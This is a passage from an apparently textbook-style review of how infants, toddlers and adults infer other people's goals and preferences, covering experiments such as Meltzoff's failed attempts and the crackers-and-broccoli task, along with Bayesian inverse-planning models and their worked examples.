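These results show that infants can infer a character's preference without seeing it make a choice. The character faced one possible goal at a time, but infants still worked out which it would choose when it could have either. The obstacles and both characters were in plain view, so this experiment also doesn't test whether infants reason about beliefs.

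### What the person was trying to do

In all these cartoons except the chase, the agent achieves its goal, so an infant could identify the goal from where the action ended. In a failed attempt, the outcome differs from the goal, and by their second year children can show how they understood the attempt through what they copy.

Children of this age don't copy everything they see. Csibra describes a study in which 14-month-olds watched a woman touch an object with her forehead, which made it light up. Most infants who see an adult do this with free hands later touch the object with their own heads. But when the woman held a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority did so. The infants seem to have understood that she used her head because her hands were busy, and that her goal was to turn on the light.

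Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, used copying to test whether 18-month-olds can infer a goal from failed attempts alone. An adult tried to pull a wooden dumbbell apart, but one hand slipped off the end. He also tried to press a button with a stick, hang a loop on a prong, drop beads into a cylinder and fit a plastic square over a post, and failed each time. He made three attempts with each object, without looking disappointed or saying what he was trying to do. After each set of attempts, the child had 20 seconds with the object.

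Forty children took part, in four groups of ten. With five objects each, every group had 50 opportunities to perform the acts.

| What the children saw | Intended acts performed, out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| The adult succeeding | 38 |
| The adult trying and failing | 40 |
| The adult handling the objects with no apparent aim | 10 |
| No demonstration | 12 |

Children who had seen only failed attempts completed the acts as well as children who had seen them completed, and took about as long. They could have copied the slips and misses instead, since nine of the ten children who saw the adult handle the objects aimlessly copied at least one of his arbitrary movements. They couldn't have found the goal by extending a pattern, because the failed attempts didn't get steadily closer to success. For instance, the stick missed the button on the left, then on the right, then above.

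The children might still have worked out what to do from the movements alone, since pulling outwards on a dumbbell suggests that it comes apart. Meltzoff therefore built a device with two mechanical arms that gripped the dumbbell, pulled, and slipped off as the adult's hands had done. Thirty new children watched the device, and another 30 watched a woman make the same failed attempt. Afterwards, 60% of those who had watched the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. In the first experiment, 6 of the 20 children in the two control groups had pulled it apart without seeing any attempt, so watching the device does not seem to have helped.

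This result is strange if much younger infants attribute goals to circles and blocks. One explanation is that the two kinds of test measure different things, since a toddler might attribute a goal to a machine and still be less inclined to copy it than to copy a person. The device was also used only with the dumbbell. The result shows that the pattern of movement was not enough to prompt the act, which leaves open whether toddlers ever attribute goals to machines.

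Tests that rely on copying may also underestimate what younger infants understand. Csibra reports that 12-month-olds fail Meltzoff's task, although infants of that age inferred the unseen goal of the chase. He suggests that the task is harder because the child has to replace the outcome it saw with a different one.

Meltzoff was careful about what the 18-month-olds had understood. His results don't show whether they attributed an intention to the adult's mind or saw only that the adult's action had a goal, as the teleological account holds. The results don't rule out goal projection either. A child who watches someone struggle to pull a dumbbell apart may come to want it apart too, and will then do what the adult was trying to do. Nothing in the experiment gave the children a reason to want something different from what the adult wanted.

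## Toddlers who must hand over a food they do not like themselves

An experiment like Meltzoff's can rule out goal projection only if the adult wants something that the child does not. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, created this difference with a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli.

### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik tested 81 children of about 14 months and 78 of about 18 months. The children first played a game of give and take to get used to handing things over. Each child then had 45 seconds to taste both foods. Observers later watched the videos without sound, so they could not hear which food the experimenter liked. They judged each child's taste from what the child ate, refused or threw on the floor. As the researchers had expected, most of the children (93%) preferred the crackers.

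The experimenter then tasted both foods in front of the child. She looked happy about one and disgusted by the other, for about ten seconds each, and said things like "Eww! Crackers!" She avoided words such as "yucky", which only some of the children would have understood. In the *matched condition* she liked the crackers, as most of the children did. In the *mismatched condition* she liked the broccoli instead.

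Finally, she held out her hand, palm up, halfway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" Her face was now neutral and her gaze favoured neither bowl, so the child could only work out what she wanted from how she had reacted earlier.

Watching an adult enjoy broccoli might have made the children want it too. To check, the researchers gave the children another 45 seconds with the food. Only six of the 159 seemed to have changed their minds, three of them in favor of the broccoli.

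### Why the adult has to disagree with the child

A child who prefers crackers could choose a bowl in several ways, and each way produces a different pattern of answers.

| How the child chooses | Matched condition (she likes crackers) | Mismatched condition (she likes broccoli) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives her the food she liked | Crackers, correct | Broccoli, correct |
| Gives her the food the child likes | Crackers, correct | Crackers, wrong |
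| Keeps the crackers and gives her the other food | Broccoli, wrong | Broccoli, correct |
| Picks a bowl at random | Correct half the time | Correct half the time |

Giving her the child's own favourite is goal projection, which only the mismatched condition can expose. (The same design can show whether an AI system confuses its principal's goal with its own.)

The matched condition is still needed, because a child who selfishly keeps the crackers will look generous and perceptive whenever the adult wants broccoli. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a later set of tests for young children, includes a version in which the experimenter always dislikes the child's favourite, so a selfish child would appear to pass.

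### What the children gave her

The table leaves out the children who gave the experimenter nothing.

| Age | Condition | Children who gave her food | Gave her the food she liked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | Matched | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 14 months | Mismatched | 8 | 1 (13%) |
| 18 months | Matched | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| 18 months | Mismatched | 26 | 18 (69%) |

The 18-month-olds did about equally well in both conditions, as we would expect if they understood what she wanted. The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, whichever food she had liked. They were mostly right when she shared their preference and mostly wrong when she didn't, so their overall score of 54%, though close to chance, was not the result of guessing.

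However, the result at 14 months depends on very few children. About two-thirds of the 14-month-olds gave the experimenter nothing. In the mismatched condition 81% gave nothing, which left eight children, seven of whom chose crackers. Nearly all the parents said their child understood requests, so most of the children who gave nothing may just have been unwilling to share with a stranger. But refusals were more common in the mismatched condition, and Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some children were puzzled to see anyone enjoy broccoli.

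When the researchers divided the 18-month-olds into a younger and an older half, the younger half were wrong 50% of the time in the mismatched condition and the older half only 8%. The change may therefore happen at around 18 months, although this comparison involves only 26 children.

Repacholi and Gopnik doubt that the 18-month-olds were just trying to get the experimenter to smile again, without thinking about what she wanted. They argue that the children found her disgusted face funny, and so had more reason to try to get her to make that face again. Some of the children also teased her by holding out food and then pulling it away. The 18-month-olds did this only with food that both they and the experimenter liked, which suggests that they knew what she wanted and were reluctant to give the food up.

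The 14-month-olds may have assumed that she shared their tastes, or they may have had no idea of personal tastes and seen crackers as simply the better food. They would give her crackers in either case, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A face in place of an action

The children in this experiment could infer little about the experimenter's preference from her actions, because she ate some of both foods. Only her expression and tone of voice showed which she liked. Inferring a desire from an emotion is different from inferring a goal from an action, and a child might be able to do one before the other. Disgust is also closely tied to food. Repacholi and Gopnik accept that the 18-month-olds may have understood tastes specifically rather than desires in general.

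In *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, Hobbs and Spelke (2015) used a reach as the evidence instead. An actor looked at two toys, such as a ball and a bear, and reached for one of them with a neutral face. After three such reaches, the experimenters moved both toys out of her sight and reach, and she asked the child for help. Eighteen 14-month-olds handed her the toy she had reached for on an average of 1.28 trials out of four, and the other toy on 1.61. Another group, which saw more reaches, also did not choose the toy she had reached for significantly more often than the other one.

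Children of the same age did seem to understand the reach itself. When Hobbs and Spelke used it in the standard swap test, 14-month-olds looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy. They also gave her the right toy if she could see it and was reaching for it as she asked. But they failed to use an earlier reach to work out what she wanted now. Two-year-olds could do this, though not reliably the first time she asked. On average, they gave her the right toy on 2.78 trials and the other on 1.56.

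These results are consistent with goal projection at 14 months but are not evidence for it. Hobbs and Spelke varied which toy the actor reached for and did not measure which the child preferred, so a child who always gave the actor its own favourite would have scored at about chance. The 14-month-olds may instead have attributed a goal to each reach without inferring a lasting preference, or they may have wanted to see what she would do with the other toy.

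Hobbs and Spelke also describe an experiment by Ma and Xu (2011) that tested whether toddlers could infer from an adult's actions that her taste differed from theirs. The adult took six boring objects out of a jar. If the jar held mostly interesting objects, she had apparently picked the boring ones on purpose, but if it held only boring ones, she had no choice. When she later asked for an object, 22-month-olds gave her a boring one in the first case and a more interesting one in the second. Sixteen-month-olds did not reliably distinguish the two cases.

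### How well the result has held up

Later work supports the finding that children under 18 months tend to give people the food that the children themselves like. In *Learning to reason about desires*, Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015) tested 84 infants aged 14 to 17 months, before training them, with several pairs of foods, such as celery and rice puffs. The experimenter always liked the food that the infant didn't. Only 24 infants gave her the food she liked, while 52 gave her the other food and eight gave her nothing. If the 76 who gave her something had chosen at random, about 38 would have given her the food she liked.

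The success at 18 months is less secure. Hobbs and Spelke cite two later studies, Wright and Poulin-Dubois (2012) and Chiarella and colleagues (2013), in which even older toddlers' ability to set aside their own preference was fragile. Poulin-Dubois, who worked on both, nonetheless describes development in general as a gradual progression from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs. It seems safest to conclude that children begin to make this distinction in the second half of their second year, and that the age at which they succeed depends partly on the kind of evidence they get.

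### Teaching infants that people disagree

Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *The child as econometrician*, suggest that it is reasonable for infants to assume at first that everyone likes the same things. Doan and colleagues explain that this is the simpler theory and accounts for most of what infants see, since people agree about many things. Infants should give it up only after seeing enough disagreement.

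Lucas and colleagues based their account on a statistical model that economists use to predict what consumers will buy. In this model, a person values each option for its features, such as saltiness, and tends to choose the option whose features add up to the most value. People can value the same feature differently. The researchers assumed that children use the choices they see to judge which explanation of people's preferences is most probable, and showed that the model fits several earlier experiments with preschool children.

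An example with invented numbers shows how an infant's view might change. Suppose an infant thinks it nine times as likely that everyone has the same tastes as that tastes differ. Suppose also that two people will seem to disagree 10% of the time if tastes are the same and 50% of the time if they differ. A disagreement is then five times as likely if tastes differ, and two disagreements are 25 times as likely. After seeing two, the infant should think it almost three times as likely that tastes differ as that they are the same (25 to 9). However, each time the infant sees two people agree, that gives some support to the theory that everyone has the same tastes, so an infant in a family that mostly agrees about food might take a long time to abandon it.

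This account predicts that infants will make the change earlier if they see more people disagree. Doan and colleagues tested the prediction with 40 infants who had failed their mismatched test. Half watched one experimenter who liked toy dogs and disliked toy trucks, and another with the opposite tastes. In one training trial, an experimenter also disliked a food that the infant preferred. The other 20 saw the same kinds of demonstration, but the experimenters agreed with each other and with the infant.

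All the infants took another mismatched test straight after the training and a third the next day, with new foods for most of them. The table shows how many gave the experimenter what she liked.

| Training | Straight after training | Next day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimenters with different tastes | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Experimenters with the same tastes | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The infants who had seen disagreement might have learned only to give people the opposite of what they themselves liked. To test this, Doan and colleagues gave 20 more infants the same training, but in the last test the experimenter liked the same food as the infant. Thirteen infants gave her that food, which was not significantly above chance. But only seven gave her the opposite of their own favourite, compared with 15 in the first experiment, and a rule of always giving the opposite can't explain that difference.

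The result is promising but needs repeating. The groups were small, and the researchers had not predicted that the training would work only on the second day. They suggest that sleep helped the infants learn, or that the first test after training gave them another example of disagreement. The infants also didn't reliably remember which experimenter liked which toy. If the training worked, they seem to have learned that tastes vary without keeping track of which person has which taste.

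### Desires before beliefs

Once children can talk, an experimenter can ask about desires and beliefs in almost the same words. Wellman and Liu (2004) put five such tasks into a scale. The first, on *diverse desires*, is a spoken version of the broccoli test. In the version given in Success for Kids with Hearing Loss' *The Theory of Mind Scale* (2014), the tester introduces a toy man called Mr. Jones and asks whether the child would like a carrot or a cookie best. The tester then says that Mr. Jones prefers the other snack and asks which one he will choose, so every child has to predict a choice that conflicts with their own preference.

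In the next task, on *diverse beliefs*, children answer a question about a character whose belief differs from their own. The remaining tasks are about a person who doesn't know something, a person with a false belief and a person who hides an emotion. Children in North America and Europe usually find each task harder than the one before. In a small brain-imaging study, *Children's belief- and desire-reasoning in the temporoparietal junction*, children correctly answered 90.3% of the questions about diverse desires and 62.3% of those about diverse beliefs.

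*Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* compares 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia, and reports that theory of mind develops in a similar order in both groups, with some cultural differences. According to the textbook chapter *Children's Understanding of the World*, Chinese and Iranian preschoolers understand that someone can lack knowledge before they understand that people can hold different beliefs. The two tasks whose order differs are both about what people know or believe, so this doesn't affect the finding that desires are easier to understand than beliefs.

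The order agrees with Wellman and Woolley's results, but it does not show that understanding desires and understanding beliefs are separate abilities, since a single ability could produce the same order if the belief tasks were just harder. The scale also does not test whether children can infer a desire from an action, because the tester tells them what Mr. Jones likes.

Some psychologists doubt that the easier tasks require children to understand desires as personal. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) describe the objection that children under four have only a notion of what is objectively desirable. *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* (Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues, 2022) explains how such a child could pass the broccoli test by thinking that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much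 as rotten meat is good for hyenas. On this view, children come to understand both desires and beliefs as personal at around four.

To test this, Schünemann and colleagues used wishes that are hard to see as good for anyone. A puppet called Tom told 61 children, aged two and a half to four, what a toy monkey should do with things that belonged to a frog. Some of his wishes were harmless, such as hanging up a necklace, and others were wicked, such as tearing up a painting. The monkey always did something else, and the child had to say what Tom had wanted. In the younger half, 21 of 31 children passed the test with wicked wishes, but only six passed a standard false-belief test. In the older half, about equal numbers passed each test.

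If both tests depended on one ability, children who passed one should also have tended to pass the other. Schünemann and colleagues found no such relation once they took age into account. This is better evidence for two separate abilities than the order of the tasks alone. But the tests differed in form, and a child could pass the one about wishes by remembering what Tom had said. The children did better on the wicked wishes than on the harmless ones, perhaps because tearing up a painting is more memorable.

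The abilities may also overlap. Fizke (2014) reports that executive function, which includes the ability to hold back a first response, is as closely related to understanding desires as to understanding beliefs when the tasks are equally complex. In these tasks, the child has to consider two people whose desires or beliefs are incompatible. Part of the usual gap between desire and belief tasks may therefore arise because researchers tend to ask simpler questions about desires.

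### Adults who assume that others agree with them

Adults know that tastes differ, but they still use their own as a guide to other people's. One form of this is what social psychologists call the *false consensus effect*, the tendency to overestimate how many people would choose as we do. Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most others would make the same choice they had.

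If we know nothing about a stranger, our own taste is some evidence of theirs, because people's tastes often agree. We go wrong when we give it too much weight or ignore better evidence, as the 14-month-olds did when they offered crackers to a woman who had just shown that she found them disgusting. *What will you want tomorrow?* reports that children, but not adults, mispredict what another person will want in the future, which is a harder version of the problem.

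## Computing a goal from a path by Bayesian inverse planning

People who guess a stranger's tastes from their own must decide how much to trust that guess once they see what the stranger does. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the observer can assign a probability to each action under each possible goal. *Bayesian inverse planning* works backwards from an action to a goal, using probabilities from a model of how a roughly rational agent would plan.

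Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare inferring a goal from a path to vision. Computer graphics turns a description of a scene into an image, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Inferring a scene or a goal is harder than producing an image or a path, because many scenes could produce the same image and many goals could produce the same path. The observer therefore needs some idea in advance of which scenes or goals are likely.

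### From a goal to an action and back

The method needs two formulas. One gives the probability of an action when we already know the goal:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The left-hand side is the probability of the action, given the goal. The *value* of an action is how good it is for an agent with that goal. In the simplest case, it is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes this action now and the best route afterwards. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets, so the result is positive even when the value is negative. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, we calculate the right-hand side for every action available to the agent and divide each result by the sum of all the results.

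The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. When β is 0, the agent picks each action with equal probability. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

The other formula is Bayes' rule, which turns the first one round:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing any actions. The first formula gives the probability of each step given the goal, and we multiply these to get P(actions | goal). P(goal | actions) is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the path.

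Suppose a walker has place A three steps to her left and place B three steps to her right. Each step lowers her utility by 1, β is 1, and the observer initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be her goal.

If she wants A, stepping left leaves her two steps from it, for a total of 3 steps, and stepping right leaves her four steps from it, for a total of 5. The two values are therefore −3 and −5, and their exponentials are 0.0498 and 0.0067. She steps left with probability 0.0498 ÷ (0.0498 + 0.0067), or 0.88. If she wants B, the totals are swapped and she steps left with probability 0.12.

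Now she steps left. Because the priors were equal, the posterior for A is 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.12), which is 0.88. At her next step, the wrong direction would again make her path two steps longer than the correct one, so the same probabilities apply. One step left favours A by about 7.4 to 1, and a second raises this to 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55 to 1, which makes the posterior 0.98.

| β | After one step left | After two steps left |
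| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

An observer who assumes a less reliable walker must see two steps to become as confident as the other observer is after one. If A and B were each a hundred steps away, the first step would still give 0.88, because that figure depends only on how much worse the other step would have been.

We can also use the posterior to predict the walker's next step. After one step left, she is heading for A with probability 0.88 and for B with probability 0.12. She will step left again with probability 0.88 if her goal is A and 0.12 if it is B, so the overall probability of another step left is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.79.

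### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements about goals follow this calculation. They showed 16 people short animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze with three marked places, A, B and C. The animations paused partway, and people rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. In the model, the alien knew the whole maze, so there was no belief to infer.

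The maze had a wall, sometimes with a gap in it. When the wall was solid, an alien that walked round it might have been heading for A or B, and people rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that led straight towards B, people who saw the same walk thought B much less likely, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. Infants show the same expectation of efficient action when a cartoon circle jumps over nothing, but here the expectation produces graded probabilities that can be compared with a model's.

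The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning. In the fixed-goal model, the alien pursues one place until it gets there. In the changing-goals model, it can switch to another place after any move, and in the subgoal model, it can visit one place on the way to another. A much simpler alternative, the last-move rule, is to infer that the alien wants whatever it most recently moved towards.

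In one further experiment, 16 people saw a complete path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In another, 23 people saw an alien travel to a goal one or more times and predicted how it would get there from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's numbers and people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

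| Model | Judging during the path | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-move rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule does almost as well as the best model in the first column because most paths led fairly directly to one place, and all the models then agree. The models are easier to tell apart when the alien's latest moves fitted A and B equally well but its earlier moves fitted one better. If it had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The last-move rule, which considers only the latest move, gave them about the same rating.

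In the experiment on new paths, people's predictions suggested that they inferred a subgoal based on the length of the detour and the number of starting points that led through the same spot. Someone who takes a small detour on the way home may just be wandering, but if she goes well out of her way to pass through the same street from both work and the doctor's, she probably has business there. The changing-goals model did badly because it treated each detour as a change of goal, and so predicted more changes at random places.

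A model that allows subgoals could fit any path by adding enough of them. Bayes' rule limits this because each extra subgoal lowers the explanation's prior probability, so adding one improves the explanation only if it makes the path much more probable.

These results are good evidence that people's judgements about goals resemble inverse planning, at least in mazes. But no single model fitted all three experiments, so it is still unclear how people choose which kind of goal to consider. The instructions also told participants that they were watching intelligent creatures, which observers outside the laboratory sometimes have to work out for themselves. The correlations measure how closely the models' inferences match people's judgements, not whether the inferences or the judgements are correct about the agent.

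### When the walker may be wrong

Now a closed box at A holds an apple and a closed box at B holds a pear. The observer knows which fruit is where, but the walker only has a belief about it, which is correct with probability 0.9 and otherwise has the two fruits swapped. She wants one of the fruits, and the observer initially considers each equally likely to be the one she wants. β is again 1.

One step left still makes it 0.88 probable that she is heading for A. But she might be heading there because she wants the apple and is right about where it is, or because she wants the pear and mistakenly believes it is there. To find the probability that she wants the apple, we add the probability that she is heading for A and is right (0.88 × 0.9) to the probability that she is heading for B and is wrong (0.12 × 0.1), which gives 0.80.

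| What she wants, and whether she is right about the boxes | Before she moves | After one step left | After two steps left | Limit with more steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, right | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Apple, wrong | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| Pear, right | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pear, wrong | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Apple in total | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

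If the boxes were further away and she kept walking left, the observer would become certain that she was heading for A, but the probability that she wants the apple would never pass 0.90. The extra steps would rule out the two cases in which she is heading for B, but they couldn't separate the two in which she is heading for A, because a woman who wants the apple and a woman who wrongly expects a pear in A take the same steps. If her opinion were right only half the time, the path would show just as clearly which box she is going to, but it would be no evidence about which fruit she wants.

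The table also shows that her path changes the observer's view of what she wants, but not of whether she is right about the boxes. The probability that she is right is 0.90 before she moves and stays at 0.90 after every step. Her path becomes evidence about her belief only if he knows what she wants. If he knows that she wants the pear, two steps to the left raise the probability that she is mistaken from 0.10 to 0.86.

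To exceed the limit of 0.90, the observer has to see what she does after she looks inside a box, as with the woman at the kitchen cupboard.

### The student and the food trucks

The student also revealed his goal by his path when he walked past the Korean food truck, found the Lebanese one round the corner and turned back. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented the first version of the model that infers both what he wanted and what he expected to find.

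In this model, the student's reward for eating at a truck depends on how much he likes its food, and he loses 1 point for each step. His belief is a set of probabilities for what might be parked in the far spot, and it changes when the spot comes into view. For each combination of likings and initial beliefs, the program works out what a roughly rational student would do, including whether he would walk round the corner to look. This kind of planning problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The program then uses Bayes' rule to compare the combinations by how probable they make his actual path. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at once, and one who liked Lebanese food best wouldn't have turned back. The path is probable only if he likes Mexican food best and thought he might find it there.

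The model has to evaluate beliefs and desires together because a strong desire can make up for a weak belief. Baker and colleagues give the example of Harold, who crosses the campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway.

The 2011 study and the larger 2017 study compared people's ratings with the full model and with simpler models that each omit part of it. Both report separate correlations for desires and beliefs.

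| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| The student's belief never changes | 0.61 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |
| Walking costs nothing | not tested | not tested | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues, with no mental states | not tested | not tested | 0.62 | 0.77 |

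A model that assumes the student has perfect knowledge can't infer a false belief, so it predictably fails on beliefs. Its lower score on desires matters more for goal attribution, because an observer who gets the student's beliefs wrong will also get some of the desires wrong.

The models in both studies fitted desires better than beliefs. The 2011 paper suggests that actions often directly show what a person wants. Someone who reaches for a glass probably wants it, but no movement shows as directly what they think it contains. Similarly, in the example with two boxes, the walker's path changed the probabilities for what she wanted but not for whether she was right.

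There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The two studies used very similar designs, each with 78 scenes and ratings from 16 people, so the second adds little independent support. The 2011 analysis left out the 24 scenes that stopped partway, because questions asked at that point had confused many participants. In 2017, Baker and colleagues left out five scenes in which the route made no sense for any combination of desires and beliefs. Scenes of this kind had produced most of the worst prediction errors in 2011.

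The 0.91 correlation for desires in 2017 also comes mainly from differences between seven broad types of scene, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot first. Within a type, the model's predictions for particular scenes were almost unrelated to people's desire ratings and modestly related to their belief ratings. A model based on motion cues predicted beliefs about as well as the full model did, so the belief ratings alone don't show that people reason about a mind. The cue-based model did, however, have ten weights fitted directly to people's answers, and its predictions fell into two clumps with little variation inside each.

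A second experiment in 2017 supports the full model more convincingly. Baker and colleagues told participants that a student liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. Participants could not see the carts and had to infer where each one was from the student's route. In one scene, the student could see the north spot from the start, went to look at the west spot, and then came back to eat at the north one. Participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west, where it must have been closed.

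This is like watching the walker when we already know that she wants the pear. Because the desire is known, the path is evidence about what the agent has seen. Across 19 scenes, the full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model with perfect knowledge, 0.61 for the motion cues and 0.46 for the model in which walking takes no effort.

### Which goals to consider, and how likely they were to begin with

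Bayes' rule divides the probability among the goals on the observer's list. If the true goal isn't on the list, the observer can become confident in a wrong one. The food-truck model could infer a preference for Mexican food only because the researchers had included the absent Mexican truck among the possible goals.

The posterior doesn't show whether the list of possible goals is a bad one. Suppose that the walker between A and B steps left, right, left and right again. With only A and B on the list, each gets a posterior probability of 0.50, which looks like ordinary uncertainty, even though the path has a probability of only about 0.011 under either goal. A third explanation is that she has no goal and is pacing, stepping each way half the time. The path has a probability of 0.0625 under that explanation, and if all three were equally likely beforehand, pacing gets a posterior probability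 of 0.74.

Leaving out a possible goal can also distort an observer's estimate of how rational the agent is. In the first maze experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, while the changing-goals model did best with β at 2. The fixed-goal model can't represent a change of mind, so it treats one as a mistake. Similarly, a person who acts for a reason we haven't thought of will look careless.

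The prior matters most when the observer has seen only a few steps. If the observer had initially given A a 10% chance, one step left would raise it to 45% and two steps to 86%. So if the walker's belief isn't in doubt, a few more steps will correct a poor prior.

When an observer is unsure what the walker believes, watching her may never overcome his prior about her goal. Suppose he likes pears and starts out 90% sure that she does too. With the closed boxes, she is right about the contents nine times out of ten, so her path can favour the apple by at most 9 to 1. That only cancels his prior, so his probability that she wants the apple can never exceed 0.50, however far she walks towards it. This is a mild form of goal projection, and it persists because he can always attribute her path to a mistake about the contents.

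### Agents who plan badly

The formula with β treats bad choices as random mistakes, and worse choices as less likely. People also make systematic mistakes, such as giving in to temptation, sticking to habits and failing to look far enough ahead. To allow for these, an observer has to infer how the agent plans as well as what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine an agent's goals. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour, and some of these pairs have completely different reward functions.

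Suppose the walker always goes to A. She may want A and plan well, want B and consistently choose the worse action (a negative β), or want nothing and simply go left. At β = −1, a walker who wants B takes her first step left with probability 0.88, the same as a walker who wants A at β = 1. Seeing more of her behaviour doesn't help, because reversing both what she wants and how she plans leaves her behaviour unchanged in every situation we could put her in.

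Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's actions isn't enough to identify its goals. A planner that always does the opposite of what is best takes only slightly longer to describe than one that always does what is best. An agent that wants nothing and just follows a list of responses is about as simple as the list. A realistic account of a person, with desires and a particular set of human weaknesses, is probably more complicated than these alternatives, so a preference for simplicity will tend to count against the correct account.

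The reply is that observers use more than behaviour and simplicity to infer goals. They assume that people mostly do what helps them get what they want, which rules out the walker with a negative β before she takes a step. They also use other evidence, such as what she says she wants and whether she looks pleased when she gets it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions of this kind, which they call *normative assumptions*, would solve the problem, but they argue that observation can't supply them. Even smiles and statements count as evidence only if we assume that people tend to smile at what they want and to say what they mean.

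The reply seems right, but limited. The argument shows that inverse planning's answers are only as good as its assumptions about planning, and that more data of the same kind won't correct a bad assumption. It doesn't show that inverse planning fails. Researchers can still test an assumption on agents whose goals they know independently, for example because they assigned those goals.

### Goals inferred from failed plans

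*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent's mistakes as the result of not thinking far enough ahead, rather than as random slips. The agent searches for a plan until it reaches a limit on effort, then heads towards the most promising point it has found. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it plans again.

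The main example is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one scene, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem. If the observer assumes that the agent looks only a few moves ahead, opening that door is strong evidence that it wanted the blue gem. An observer who assumed good planning would conclude that it had never wanted the blue gem, and one who judged only by the outcome could not tell which gem it wanted.

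*Sequential Inverse Plan Search* is an algorithm that starts with a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with the beginning of a plan. As the agent moves, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It can also replace poor guesses with new ones. It extends a guessed plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, which saves a lot of computation. The standard method has to work out in advance what the agent should do from every position, for every possible goal. In the maze with the gems, the standard method took an average of 154 seconds per step, and Sequential Inverse Plan Search took 0.86 seconds.

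In a pilot study, eight people judged the goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which involved poor or failed plans. The algorithm's correlation with their judgements was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a version of the standard method that used a β-style rule for slips and had the advantage of seeing all the paths beforehand. One of the paths illustrates the difference. The agent picked up a key, seemed to be heading for the yellow gem, and then turned back for a second key that it needed for the blue one. People and the algorithm both switched to blue, but the standard method continued to give yellow a high probability, because its rule allows for an agent accidentally undoing its last few steps.

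Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured the algorithm's accuracy. Three-quarters of the way along a path, it ranked the true gem first 74% of the time. The standard method did no better than chance, at 33%, because it hadn't finished its calculations. The version that was given the paths beforehand got 80%. The test partly favored the new algorithm, since its own model of planning had generated the paths with bad plans. When five volunteers produced the paths instead, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a task about spelling words with blocks. These results are encouraging because the algorithm had no information about how these people plan.

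This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the algorithm still rests on an assumption about planning. But the assumption is more realistic, and the researchers could check it because they knew the goals. The algorithm accounts for one kind of weakness but not others, such as temptation. It also chooses from a short list of final goals, while people pursue an open-ended range of goals, many of them only as steps towards something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who had AI systems partly in mind, argue that a system that helps people shouldn't take someone's failure to achieve a goal as evidence that the person never wanted it.

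### A network with beliefs and desires that can be edited

All these models need someone to write down the layout, the costs and how the agent plans, which is hard outside a maze. Some researchers have language models estimate the probabilities instead, which suits videos of people at home. Doering and colleagues train a neural network on paths but make it represent beliefs and desires separately, as inverse planning does.

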